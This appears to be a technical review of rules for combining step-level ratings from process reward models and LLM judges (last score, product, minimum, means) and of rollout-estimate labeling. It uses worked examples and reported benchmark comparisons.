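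The last rating is a poor summary if the judge considers each step in isolation. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) prompts the judge to focus only on the transition from the previous step to the next. An ideal judge following this prompt would mark the four steps of the pencil trace 1, 0, 1, 1, because dividing 48 by 3 gives 16. The last mark is 1 even though the answer is wrong. If the judge carries errors forward, as the prompts of Pandit and colleagues and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the last mark reflects the earlier mistake.

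The minimum and product are 0 under both conventions, but the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.25. When every later step depends on the mistake, as here, the mean measures how early the mistake came, not how many separate mistakes there were. Fractional ratings can also distort the product when errors carry forward. For example, one suspected error that gives three steps a rating of 0.4 each multiplies the score by 0.064.

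For **success forecasts**, the last step's forecast is a suitable overall score. Let qₜ be the forecast after step t. A model can learn these forecasts from final answers alone, as *AutoPSV* (2024) states in a theorem. Its verifier is trained to predict a label from each partial solution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is the average label, which is the share of such partial solutions that end correctly.

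Let q₀ be the chance of success before the first step. As long as none of the forecasts before the last is zero,

qₙ = q₀ × (q₁/q₀) × (q₂/q₁) × … × (qₙ/qₙ₋₁)

Each ratio measures how much a step raised or lowered the chance of success, so the last forecast already combines the effects of all the steps. With n steps, multiplying the forecasts together would count the first step's ratio n times, the second step's n − 1 times and the last step's only once.

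Here are invented forecasts for two solutions to the same hard question:

- Right solution: 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.98
- Wrong solution: 0.40, 0.60, 0.45

The last forecast ranks the right solution higher (0.98 against 0.45), but the minimum (0.30 against 0.40) and the product (0.093 against 0.108) rank the wrong one higher. The right solution's early forecasts are low because the question is hard, and higher forecasts later on can't raise the minimum or the product. Using the first forecast as the score has the same weakness, since it stays close to the solver's success rate on the question.

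*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* argues for the same division, using the product or minimum for correctness ratings and the last score for models trained on rollout estimates, which are the success rates of sampled continuations. The division isn't always clear. The same researchers also trained models on labels that count a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If each continuation from a step has a 30% chance of success, the expected rollout estimate is 0.30, but the chance that the step is labeled correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. A model trained on these labels predicts something closer to whether the solution can still be saved.

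A drawback of using only the last score is that the earlier scores no longer affect the result. According to *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), this effectively turns a process reward model into an outcome reward model. The practice is still common. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) scores each solution by its final step, and the documentation of scorio, a software package that implements several of these rules, describes the last score as the common default.

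### Three pairs of traces

The next examples use invented correctness ratings. Each pair has one wrong and one right solution to the same question, and a good rule should score the right one higher.

- **Pair 1.** The wrong trace has ratings of 0.95, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The right trace has ten steps, all rated 0.85.
- **Pair 2.** The right trace contains a slip that the solver notices and repairs, with ratings of 0.90, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The wrong trace has ratings of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60.
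- **Pair 3.** The wrong trace has nineteen steps rated 0.95 and one, in the middle, rated 0.10. The right trace has five steps, all rated 0.88.

Each cell gives the wrong trace's score and then the right trace's, with the higher one in bold.

| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0.950**, 0.850 | 0.700, **0.900** | **0.950**, 0.880 |
| Last | **0.900**, 0.850 | 0.600, **0.950** | **0.950**, 0.880 |
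| Arithmetic mean | 0.790, **0.850** | 0.675, **0.800** | **0.908**, 0.880 |
| Geometric mean | 0.730, **0.850** | 0.674, **0.713** | 0.849, **0.880** |
| Minimum | 0.300, **0.850** | **0.600**, 0.200 | 0.100, **0.880** |
| Product | **0.208**, 0.197 | **0.206**, 0.132 | 0.038, **0.528** |

In pair 1, the first and last ratings don't reflect the error because it is in step 2. The product includes the 0.30 rating, but the right trace's ten mildly low ratings reduce its score slightly more than the one very low rating reduces the wrong trace's score. If the right trace had nine steps instead of ten, its product would be 0.232 and it would score higher than the wrong trace.

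In pair 2, the minimum and product penalise the correct trace for a slip that didn't affect its answer. In pair 3, a serious error among nineteen good steps barely lowers the arithmetic mean but gives the trace a low minimum.

The geometric mean scores the right trace higher in all three pairs, but it can fail too. If the wrong trace in pair 3 had 29 steps rated 0.95 instead of 19, its geometric mean would be 0.881, just above the right trace's 0.880.

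### Length

The product of the step ratings falls with every step rated below 1. Splitting a step rated 0.9 into two steps each rated 0.9 cuts the product by a tenth, though the reasoning hasn't changed.

Deleting a step has the opposite effect. Zheng gives an example with ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Removing the step rated 0.7 raises the product from 0.454 to 0.648, a gain of 43%, and raises the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.865, a gain of 5%. If the other ratings stay fixed, deletion affects the rules as follows:

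- The product rises whenever the deleted step's rating was below 1, even if the argument needed that step.
- The geometric mean rises only if the deleted rating was below the trace's geometric mean.
- The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single worst one.
- The last rating changes only if the deleted step was the last.

In practice the other ratings may change, because the judge now reads a solution with a gap in it. Zheng tested this by deleting a step from one solution, rescoring the shortened version and putting it into the pool in place of another solution. In all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, the edit changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points but ranged from 0.7 to 26.7, and three of the 14 differences were not statistically significant.

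The length penalty can also make a useless judge look informative. Suppose a judge rates every step of every trace 0.9. A trace with n steps then has a product of 0.9ⁿ, so shorter traces score higher. Since wrong solutions tend to have more steps, this judge would have an AUROC above 0.5 even though it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Its mean, minimum, first and last scores would all be 0.9, and the AUROC for each would be 0.5. Researchers who use the product can check for this by calculating how well the number of steps alone predicts the outcome label.

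The minimum also depends on trace length, though less strongly. If a judge's ratings of sound steps were spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, the lowest rating would average 0.76 in a four-step trace and 0.71 in a 30-step one.

Adding up log-odds instead of log-probabilities can reverse the bias. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this rule, Σ log(rₜ/(1 − rₜ)), among others. Every rating above 0.5 adds to the total, so a solution with ten steps rated 0.85 scores twice as high as one with five such steps.

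### Dilution

One bad step has less effect on an average as the trace gets longer. If a step has rating b and the other n − 1 steps have rating a, the arithmetic mean is

a − (a − b)/n

In pair 3, a is 0.95 and b is 0.10, so the error lowers the mean by 0.85/20, or about 0.04. In a five-step trace, the same error would lower it by 0.17. A solver could therefore raise its mean score by padding a flawed solution with easy, correct remarks, such as restating the question, but padding can't raise the minimum or the product.

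The geometric mean dilutes an error less than the arithmetic mean does. With the same ratings it equals a × (b/a)^(1/n), which for pair 3 is 0.95 × 0.89. The error lowers the score by about 0.10, more than twice the drop under the arithmetic mean. Ratings near zero lower the geometric mean especially sharply. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for problems with images because misreading one value in a diagram can invalidate everything that follows.

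### Self-correction

A solver may write 60 − 18 = 48, notice the mistake and continue with 42. The bad subtraction deserves a low correctness rating, so the minimum rating stays low even if the rest of the solution is correct. This is a failure if the score is meant to predict whether the final answer is correct, but not if it is meant to show whether the trace contains an error.

Success forecasts handle a corrected mistake more naturally, because the last forecast reflects the correction. Averaging the step ratings also lets the score recover after a mistake, but equally so whether or not the solver fixed it.

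Another solution is to change the judge's instructions instead of the rule for combining ratings. In its judge prompt, *OPV* (2025) warns that some steps may look incorrect at first but be corrected later, and asks the judge to evaluate the solution as a whole. The judge can then pass a step whose error is later corrected, so that step no longer lowers the trace's minimum score. This works only if the judge sees the later steps, not just those up to the one it is rating.

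### Coarse ratings and ties

Many prompted judges rate each step only yes or no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the minimum and the product are always equal, because both are 1 when every step passes and 0 otherwise. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution's correctness as the product of its step verdicts.

Rounding can also change which rules succeed. Suppose the judge passes every step that it would have rated 0.5 or higher:

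| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | tie | tie | tie |
| Arithmetic mean | right trace wins | wrong trace wins | right trace wins |
| Minimum or product | right trace wins | wrong trace wins | right trace wins |

The product now gets pair 1 right because the ten slightly doubtful ratings have all become passes. The mean now gets pair 3 right but pair 2 wrong. In pair 2, the wrong trace's middling ratings have all become passes, and the only failure is the mistake that was later corrected.

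With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Researchers usually prevent this by replacing zeros with a small positive number ε. If k of n steps fail and the rest are rated 1, the score is ε^(k/n), which depends only on the share of failed steps. The geometric mean then ranks traces in the same order as the arithmetic mean, so its extra sensitivity to very bad steps doesn't affect the ranking.

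Many traces still tie when each is scored by its minimum rating on a five-point scale. Suppose a judge gives each sound step a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2, independently. About 99% of sound 20-step traces will then have a minimum of 4, and best-of-N has to break the ties by an arbitrary rule, such as keeping the first solution in the list. The mean of 20 five-point ratings can take 81 values, so it can separate traces that the minimum can't, although some of those differences will be noise.

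When each step gets a yes-or-no verdict, some rules use the position of an error to tell traces apart. One rule in *Grounding the Score* divides the position of the first failed step by the number of steps, and gives 1 if no step fails. A trace that first fails at step 2 of 10 scores 0.2, and one that first fails at step 8 scores 0.8. But a 10-step trace that fails only at its last step scores 10/10, or 1, the same as a flawless trace. Dividing the number of steps before the first failure by the total would avoid this tie, giving 0.9 for the late failure and 1 for the flawless trace.

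## Which combined score tracks correct answers best?

No rule for combining step scores has been best in every comparison. As expected from the probability argument, the last score tends to work well with models that forecast success, while the minimum or product tends to work well with models that rate correctness. But using the matching rule usually raises best-of-N accuracy by only about one percentage point, and with some solvers and kinds of question it makes no difference or lowers accuracy.

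Most of this evidence comes from trained process reward models, not prompted judges. Nearly all of it uses best-of-N or voting, so it doesn't show which rule would have the highest AUROC.

### The Qwen team's comparison of last, product and minimum

The most detailed comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a fairly small mathematics model, to generate eight solutions to each question from seven benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad problems. For each reward model, they scored every solution in three ways, using the last step's score, the product of the step scores and the minimum step score. Under each method, they kept the highest-scoring solution to each question. They repeated the experiment with solutions from a model about ten times as large.

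For the smaller solver, majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers, was right 66.2% of the time on average. At least one of the eight answers was right for 74.7% of questions, so no rule for picking among them could do better than that.

The team concluded that the last score works significantly better than the product or minimum for several models trained on rollout estimates, and that the opposite holds for models trained on labels from judges or people. The team's detailed results only partly support this. The table gives average best-of-8 accuracy with the smaller solver, and the best rule for each model is in bold.

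| Reward model | Source of training labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | rollouts | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen 7B with Math-Shepherd labels | rollouts | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B with PRM800K labels | people | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
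| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and a judge in agreement | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and a judge in agreement | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 |

The last score was best for only one of the four models trained on rollouts, and for none of them with the larger solver.

The fairest test of the theory is the pair of Qwen 7B models, because both started from the same base model and differ mainly in their labels. The last score beat the product by 1.1 points with rollout labels but lost by 0.2 with human labels. With the larger solver, it lost by 0.2 points with rollout labels and by 0.8 with human labels. Using rollout labels instead of human ones therefore improved the last score relative to the product with both solvers, as expected, though the last score won only once.

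The choice of rule can also change which reward model looks better. The model with human labels leads by 64.9% to 64.3% under the product, but the model with rollout labels leads by 65.4% to 64.7% under the last score. A researcher who used only one rule could mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the labels.

### Multiple-choice questions and other exceptions

Much of the mismatch between the team's conclusion and the averages comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. On that benchmark, the product beat the last score for all four models trained on rollouts, by 1.3 to 5.5 points. Without it, the last score has the highest average for three of the four, though one of those leads is less than 0.1 points. On olympiad problems, the last score was best for all four.

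The gap between the product and the last score on MMLU STEM was much wider with the larger solver. With RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, selecting by the product gave a right answer 83.4% of the time and selecting by the last score only 67.1%, while majority voting reached 84.9%. The last score also did badly on questions from China's university entrance exam, some of which are multiple-choice. With the smaller solver, it trailed the product by 2.3 to 8.6 points across the four models.

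The training data may explain the gap. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow training sets come from two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The answers in those collections are mostly numbers and expressions. A closing step such as "the answer is (C)" would be unfamiliar to a model trained on them, so its last score could be unreliable even if its earlier scores were sound. This explanation is untested, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing rules on the question format they will be used for.

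Training on final answers doesn't guarantee that the last score will work well, either. Two versions of EurusPRM derive their step scores from a model trained only on whether whole solutions were right. With the smaller solver, the last score was the worst rule for both, at 58.8% and 58.9%, compared with 62.5% and 63.0% for the minimum. This may be because such a score can measure how much a step changed the predicted outcome rather than the predicted outcome itself, so the last score would omit the effect of every earlier step.

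The best rule can also depend on the solver. For two Skywork-PRM models, taking the last score worked best of the three rules with the smaller solver and worst with the larger one.

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) repeated a best-of-8 test three times with the same small Qwen solver and ten reward models. On Minerva Math, which the Qwen team also used, the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the reward model. Minerva Math has only 272 questions, so a difference of 1.8 points is five questions. Applying every rule to the same eight solutions removes some of this variation, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is still weak evidence that one rule is better.

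The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of rule. With the product rule and the smaller solver, accuracy ranged from 61.6% for the weakest model to 69.3% for the strongest, a spread of 7.7 points. For any one model, the three rules differed by at most 4.1 points, and for most models by less than 2. With the strongest reward model and the larger solver, the rules reached 70.7%, 70.7% and 70.6%. Good step scores tend to make the rules agree. If every score in a sound solution is close to 1 and a flawed solution has low scores from its first error onwards, the last score, product and minimum all give the same ranking.

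### When the last score is an answer check

The last step of a solution usually states the final answer, so a high score there may mean only that the answer looks right.

Suppose three solutions to the pencil problem end as follows:

- The first subtracts correctly and concludes that each cup holds 14 pencils.
- The second writes 60 − 18 = 48, then 48 ÷ 3 = 14, and reaches the same conclusion.
- The third makes the same bad subtraction, divides correctly and concludes that each cup holds 16.

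A model that solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the last line might give these solutions last scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. These scores agree perfectly with the outcome labels, but they don't distinguish the sound solution from the one with two cancelling errors. They would be the same even if all the earlier steps were nonsense.

The Qwen team found a pattern consistent with this. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, the final step had the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time. If every step were equally likely to have the lowest score, the final step of a ten-step solution would have it 10% of the time. The share was much lower for the team's own released models.

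When the final step has the lowest score, the minimum and the last score are the same number. A researcher might report the minimum thinking it shows the weakest step in the reasoning, but for many solutions it is only the score of the answer line. The product has a milder version of the same problem because the lowest score affects it most.

The team argues that developers caused this shift by tuning their models for best-of-N accuracy, which rewards right answers however the solver reached them. But good forecasting would also produce part of the pattern. Once a solver has committed to a wrong answer, its chance of success is zero, so the last forecast should be the lowest. With the benchmarks weighted equally, all eight solutions failed on about a quarter of the questions, so at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong. A perfect forecaster would give most of those solutions their lowest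 score at the last step. The 40% figure therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models ignored the reasoning.

Recalculating the combined scores without the step that states the answer shows how much their agreement with outcome labels depends on that step. If agreement barely changes, the earlier ratings are informative without it.

### Which rules suit correctness ratings?

Zeng and colleagues compared the minimum, the mean and the last of the step scores from VersaPRM, a reward model for fourteen subjects that include law, history and physics. They labeled its training data by giving a larger language model the correct answer and having it find the first bad step in each solution. They tested the three combined scores on 2,059 multiple-choice questions, with 128 sampled solutions to each. The minimum gave the best results overall, both for picking the top-scoring solution (best-of-N)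 and for voting weighted by the scores. With 16 solutions per question, weighted voting with the minimum was right 61.22% of the time, compared with 57.15% for plain majority voting.

The training data may explain why the last score did worse. It excluded every step after the first bad one, so the model had no examples of how to score a step that follows a mistake. The last step of a flawed solution usually follows a mistake, and its score is then little better than a guess. The minimum can instead use the score of the mistake itself. The Qwen team also removed the steps after the first error from its training data, and with the smaller solver, both of its released models did worse under the last score than under either alternative.

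Gadetsky and colleagues found almost no difference between the last score and the product. They trained a reward model without human labels or reference answers, using the probabilities that a general-purpose language model gave to a plus or a minus sign after each step. In best-of-8 tests on three mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was as follows:

| Solver | Last | Product |
|---|---|---|
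| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.1 |

The product and the last score nearly tie, although the product might seem the natural choice for correctness ratings. The model was instructed to mark every step after a mistake as incorrect, which may explain the near-tie. If the trained scorer learned to do this, its last score would contain much the same information as the product.

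In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues compared five other rules on problems with images. Each score came from a trained reward model, and the solvers were three sizes of InternVL2.5, a model that reads images and text. Besides the geometric mean and the position of the first failed step, they tested:

- the share of steps that pass
- a streak score, which gives extra credit for unbroken runs of passing steps
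- a late-weighted mean, in which the second step counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on

| Rule | 8B solver | 26B solver | 38B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 32.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| Geometric mean | **41.7** | **46.8** | **55.2** |
| Position of first failure | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of steps that pass | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Streak score | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
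| Late-weighted mean | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

The five rules ranked in the same order with every solver, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance than if it came from a single comparison. Even the worst rule achieved about three-quarters of the best rule's improvement over a single solution.

The late-weighted mean did worst by a clear margin. In a ten-step solution, it gives the second step about 4% of the total weight and the ninth about 16%. If the solver misreads a diagram early and then reasons correctly from the wrong value, the error barely affects the score. This is a reason not to emphasise late steps when the ratings measure each step's correctness, although the experiment didn't test using the last step's score alone.

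The geometric mean's lead of 0.7 to 1.0 points over the share of passing steps is harder to interpret. The researchers' method moves a step's score towards neutral when the step depends on a doubtful reading of the image. This adjustment changes the geometric mean but not the share of passing steps, because the score stays on the same side of the pass mark. Part of the lead may therefore come from the adjustment, and that part would not appear with ordinary step ratings.

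### Why voting can favour a different rule

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the best rule also depends on how the scores are used. It compared seven rules using 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, an older mathematics model. The minimum worked well for best-of-N, and the product worked well for votes weighted by each solution's score. The last score was weak for reward models trained on human labels and much better for those trained on rollout labels, the same pattern the Qwen team later described.

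Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but weighted voting adds them, so their size matters too. Suppose four solutions agree on a wrong answer, and each has four steps rated 0.6. Two other solutions agree on the right answer, and each has five steps rated 0.9.

| Rule | Wrong answer's total | Right answer's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 | 2 × 0.90 = 1.80 | wrong answer |
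| Product | 4 × 0.13 = 0.52 | 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 | right answer |

Both rules rank each right solution above each wrong one, so best-of-N would succeed with either. Only the product separates the scores widely enough to overcome the wrong answer's extra votes. This helps when the step ratings are good, but if a judge rates one wrong solution unusually highly, the product also gives that solution unusual influence over the vote.

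Sun and colleagues report results for a problem in which a robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the solver has to find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 metres, received 139 votes with a total score of 11.3. The right answer, 10 metres, received 99 votes with a total score of 23.7. Majority voting would have chosen the wrong answer, but the weighted vote chose the right one.

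### Why averaging can work for forecasts

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got good results from the arithmetic mean of its step scores, although in theory averaging a success forecast at the last step with earlier ones should only dilute it, because the last forecast already takes account of everything before it. The scorer is a small model that reads the solver's internal activity at the end of each step. In training, steps were labelled right or wrong according to whether the whole solution was right, with a third category to absorb doubtful steps. The scores are therefore closer to predictions of the outcome than to ratings of each step.

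The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each of 260 competition problems. Averaged over the six competitions, the method was right 58.78% of the time, compared with 54.17% for majority voting and 46.44% for choosing at random. It solved 137 problems, 13 more than majority voting. Six of the seven other reward models did worse than majority voting. The experiment shows that the mean of the step scores can be useful, but not that it beats the last step's score, because the methods also differ in their scorers and training data.

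Averaging could help because real forecasts are noisy. Suppose the last forecast is 0.5 higher on average for correct solutions than for wrong ones, but each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both forecasts and errors are normally distributed, the AUROC of the last forecast is 0.88. Early forecasts are less informative, so suppose the gap between correct and wrong solutions is only 0.3 when forecasts are averaged over ten steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation to about 0.09, and the AUROC rises to 0.99. If every step of a solution has the same error, averaging removes none of it, and the AUROC falls to 0.76.

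The mean of the step ratings is more useful when a judge's mistakes vary from step to step than when one misunderstanding of the question affects every rating. To estimate which is happening, researchers can have the judge rate the same trace several times and check whether the step ratings rise and fall together. This won't reveal a misunderstanding that the judge has every time.

### What the first step predicts

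The first step of a solution can strongly affect the final answer. *First-Step Advantage* (2023) found that small models solved more mathematics problems when a larger model helped them start correctly. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that errors in the first step also harmed the final answer disproportionately in newer models that write long traces. The researchers saved computation by using a reward model to discard weak first steps before the solver continued.

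These findings about the quality of the first step don't imply that a judge's rating of that step is a good overall score. Most first steps are sound, so a flawed first step can greatly reduce the chance of a correct answer and still explain few of the failures. Suppose 95% of solutions start with a sound step, and 70% of those end correctly, compared with 20% of solutions with a flawed first step. Even a perfect judge of first steps would then have an AUROC of only 0.55, because 88% of the wrong solutions also began with a sound step.

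Errors in the ratings weaken the prediction further. If the judge passes 90% of sound first steps and flags 70% of flawed ones, the AUROC falls to 0.53. The 16-pencil trace is a typical case that the first rating misses, because its mistake is in step 2.

A success forecast made after the first step mostly reflects how hard the question is, but researchers can compare it with the solver's usual success rate on that question. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this when it labels training steps that come shortly before a suspected error. It divides the share of successful continuations from a step by the solver's success rate on the whole question, and caps the result at 1. If a solver succeeds in 40% of its attempts from scratch and 36% of its continuations from a given step, the adjusted label is 0.90. The raw figure of 0.36 would make a reasonable step on a hard question look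 like a mistake. The same division could make first-step forecasts easier to compare across questions. It wouldn't change their order within a question, unless the cap created ties, because the divisor is the same for every solution.

Restating the problem is another common way to begin, especially in a long trace. A judge will rightly rate a restatement highly whether or not the solution succeeds. If nearly every trace starts this way, the first ratings will hardly vary, and it would be better to test the first step that chooses a method.

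### How far the results apply to prompted judges

None of the comparisons above covers a prompted judge's first, last and average ratings together. In the closest experiment, the Qwen team used two general-purpose models, QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judges. Each judge marked every step as correct or incorrect, and the team kept the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct. The team didn't report results for the last verdict, minimum or product with these judges.

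| Method of choosing from eight solutions | Smaller solver | Larger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no judge | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| QwQ, share of correct steps | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, share of correct steps | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| QwQ, pairwise knockout | **67.6** | **70.3** |
| Qwen2.5-72B, pairwise knockout | 66.6 | 67.7 |

In the knockout, the judge compared two whole solutions at a time until one remained. This did better than the same judge's step verdicts in three of four cases. Step verdicts did worse than majority voting in all four, but they may still have contained some information. Majority voting uses the agreement between eight solutions, which a judge that marks each solution separately doesn't have.

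Ties between solutions with every step marked correct may also have made the step verdicts less effective at picking out correct answers. One way to handle these ties is to use the verdicts to remove solutions with a step marked incorrect, then take a majority vote among the rest.

The findings on trained models are most likely to carry over to the judge when its prompt asks for the same kind of rating those models give, either a step's correctness or the chance of eventual success. But if the judge can see the whole trace, it could be checking the final answer when it rates the last step, whichever rating the prompt asks for.

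Long traces are a more serious problem. The solutions in VersaPRM's training data have about six labelled steps each, whereas a modern reasoning trace can have more than a hundred. Suppose a judge catches every real error but also flags 2% of sound steps, and it rates a mix of sound 154-step traces and traces of the same length with one isolated error. The minimum has an AUROC of 0.52, because about 96% of the sound traces contain a false alarm and so score zero, as the flawed traces do. The share of passing steps does better, at about 0.66, because the flawed traces have one extra flag on average. Neither rule is good, and their ranking is the reverse of what the VersaPRM experiment would suggest.

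Because the best rule depends on so many details, choosing it on one set of questions and reporting its performance on another is safest. Using the same questions for both exaggerates the chosen rule's performance. If six rules were equally good and their measured accuracies had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the rule with the highest measured accuracy would appear about 1.3 points better than it was. Real rules all use the same ratings, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still be as large as many of the differences between rules in these experiments.

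## Can one step be checked by finishing the solution many times?

Outcome labels describe whole solutions, but researchers can also use them to assess a single step. They stop a solution after that step and have a model finish it several times. The share of completions that reach the correct final answer is called the rollout estimate. It requires a reference answer but no expert, so developers have used it to label millions of steps.

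### From success rates to a value for each step

Suppose a model finishes the 16-pencil trace eight times from each point. The change for a step is the rollout estimate after it minus the estimate before it.

| Stopped after | Correct endings | Rollout estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | |
| Step 1: five boxes hold 60 pencils | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Step 2: 60 − 18 = 48 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
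| Step 3: 48 ÷ 3 = 16 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Step 4: each cup holds 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 |

The bad subtraction causes by far the largest drop. The changes add up to −0.75, the whole fall from 0.75 to 0, but they don't measure how much each step is at fault. Step 3 divides correctly but has a negative value because the solver is less likely to notice the mistake after building on it. Step 1 is correct and necessary, but its value is zero because the solver would have worked out the 60 anyway.

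In reinforcement learning, this change is called the step's "advantage". Du, Hoyle and colleagues use it to define a step's importance in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). In their example, a strong model evaluates a logical expression. If the model reaches the right answer from every point in the solution, even a step that works out an essential part of the expression has an advantage of zero.

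Two of the eight continuations recovered from the bad subtraction, so it passes under the common rule that a step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team tried stricter thresholds, but the resulting models got worse at choosing solutions and finding errors. A stricter rule probably rejects too many sound steps on hard questions. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes from a binomial model of these counts that "correct" labels are least reliable when few continuations succeeded.

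### How noisy are eight samples?

Chance alone can make the number of correct endings out of eight fall from six to two. If the true success rate were 50% both before and after a step, two sets of eight continuations would still differ by four or more correct endings about 8% of the time. In a 154-step trace with a constant 50% success rate, about 12 steps would appear to change the rate by at least 50 percentage points.

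Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest change that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of continuations at each point. With p at 0.5, the worst case, the formula gives:

| Continuations at each point | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 |
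| 16 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 392 | 0.10 |

Larger samples take a lot of computation. *StepWiser* sampled 16 continuations per step, and labelling solutions to 40,000 problems took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each step. They assumed that the success rate stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, so they could pool neighbouring steps to estimate it more precisely. A level stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a jump of 0.1. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it changed the success rate by more than 0.1 and they could place the jump at exactly that step.

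To test the pooled method, they split the continuations at each point into two halves. Of the steps the method selected using one half, 97–99% passed again on the other, compared with only 10–36% when they tested each step separately. The pooled method is less suitable when success rises gradually. In simulations where the rise took ten steps, it still credited a single step 67% of the time, although such gradual rises seemed uncommon in the real traces.

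### Why a correct ending doesn't show that the step was correct

A model can ignore a false step, correct it or carry it forward, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). If the model ignores or corrects the step, it can still reach the right answer, so a false step may have a high rollout estimate. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), for example, some models called an inserted arithmetic error a typo and recalculated.

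Strong reasoning models very often recover from wrong steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered models' own correct reasoning traces and had the models continue. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with normal reasoning between them. The true recovery rate may be somewhat lower, because some of the "wrong" steps may have been harmless. The paper's printed example of a wrong step is a correct restatement of the problem. The researchers also used only problems that every model had already solved.

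The estimate depends heavily on which model finishes the solution. In one test, the researchers altered QwQ-32B's traces about 30% of the way through and sampled eight continuations of each trace per model. QwQ-32B got most of the eight right on 99.3% of problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 67.1%. Both models continued from the same text, so the correctness of the steps can't explain the difference.

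Two equally correct versions of a step can also have different rollout estimates if they are worded differently. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%, and final accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other alteration.

Near the end of a trace, the estimate may mainly reflect the stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They answered correctly 95% and 98.7% of the time when given corrupted reasoning with a correct answer line, but only 40% and 35% of the time when given sound reasoning with a wrong answer line.

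Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared rollout labels with human step labels from PRM800K. They used seven Qwen models to finish the solutions and counted a step as correct if any continuation succeeded. The accuracy of these labels ranged from 61% to 67%, and larger models didn't do better. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%, compared with 66.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. One likely reason is that a stronger solver fails less often after a correct step but also recovers more often from a wrong one.

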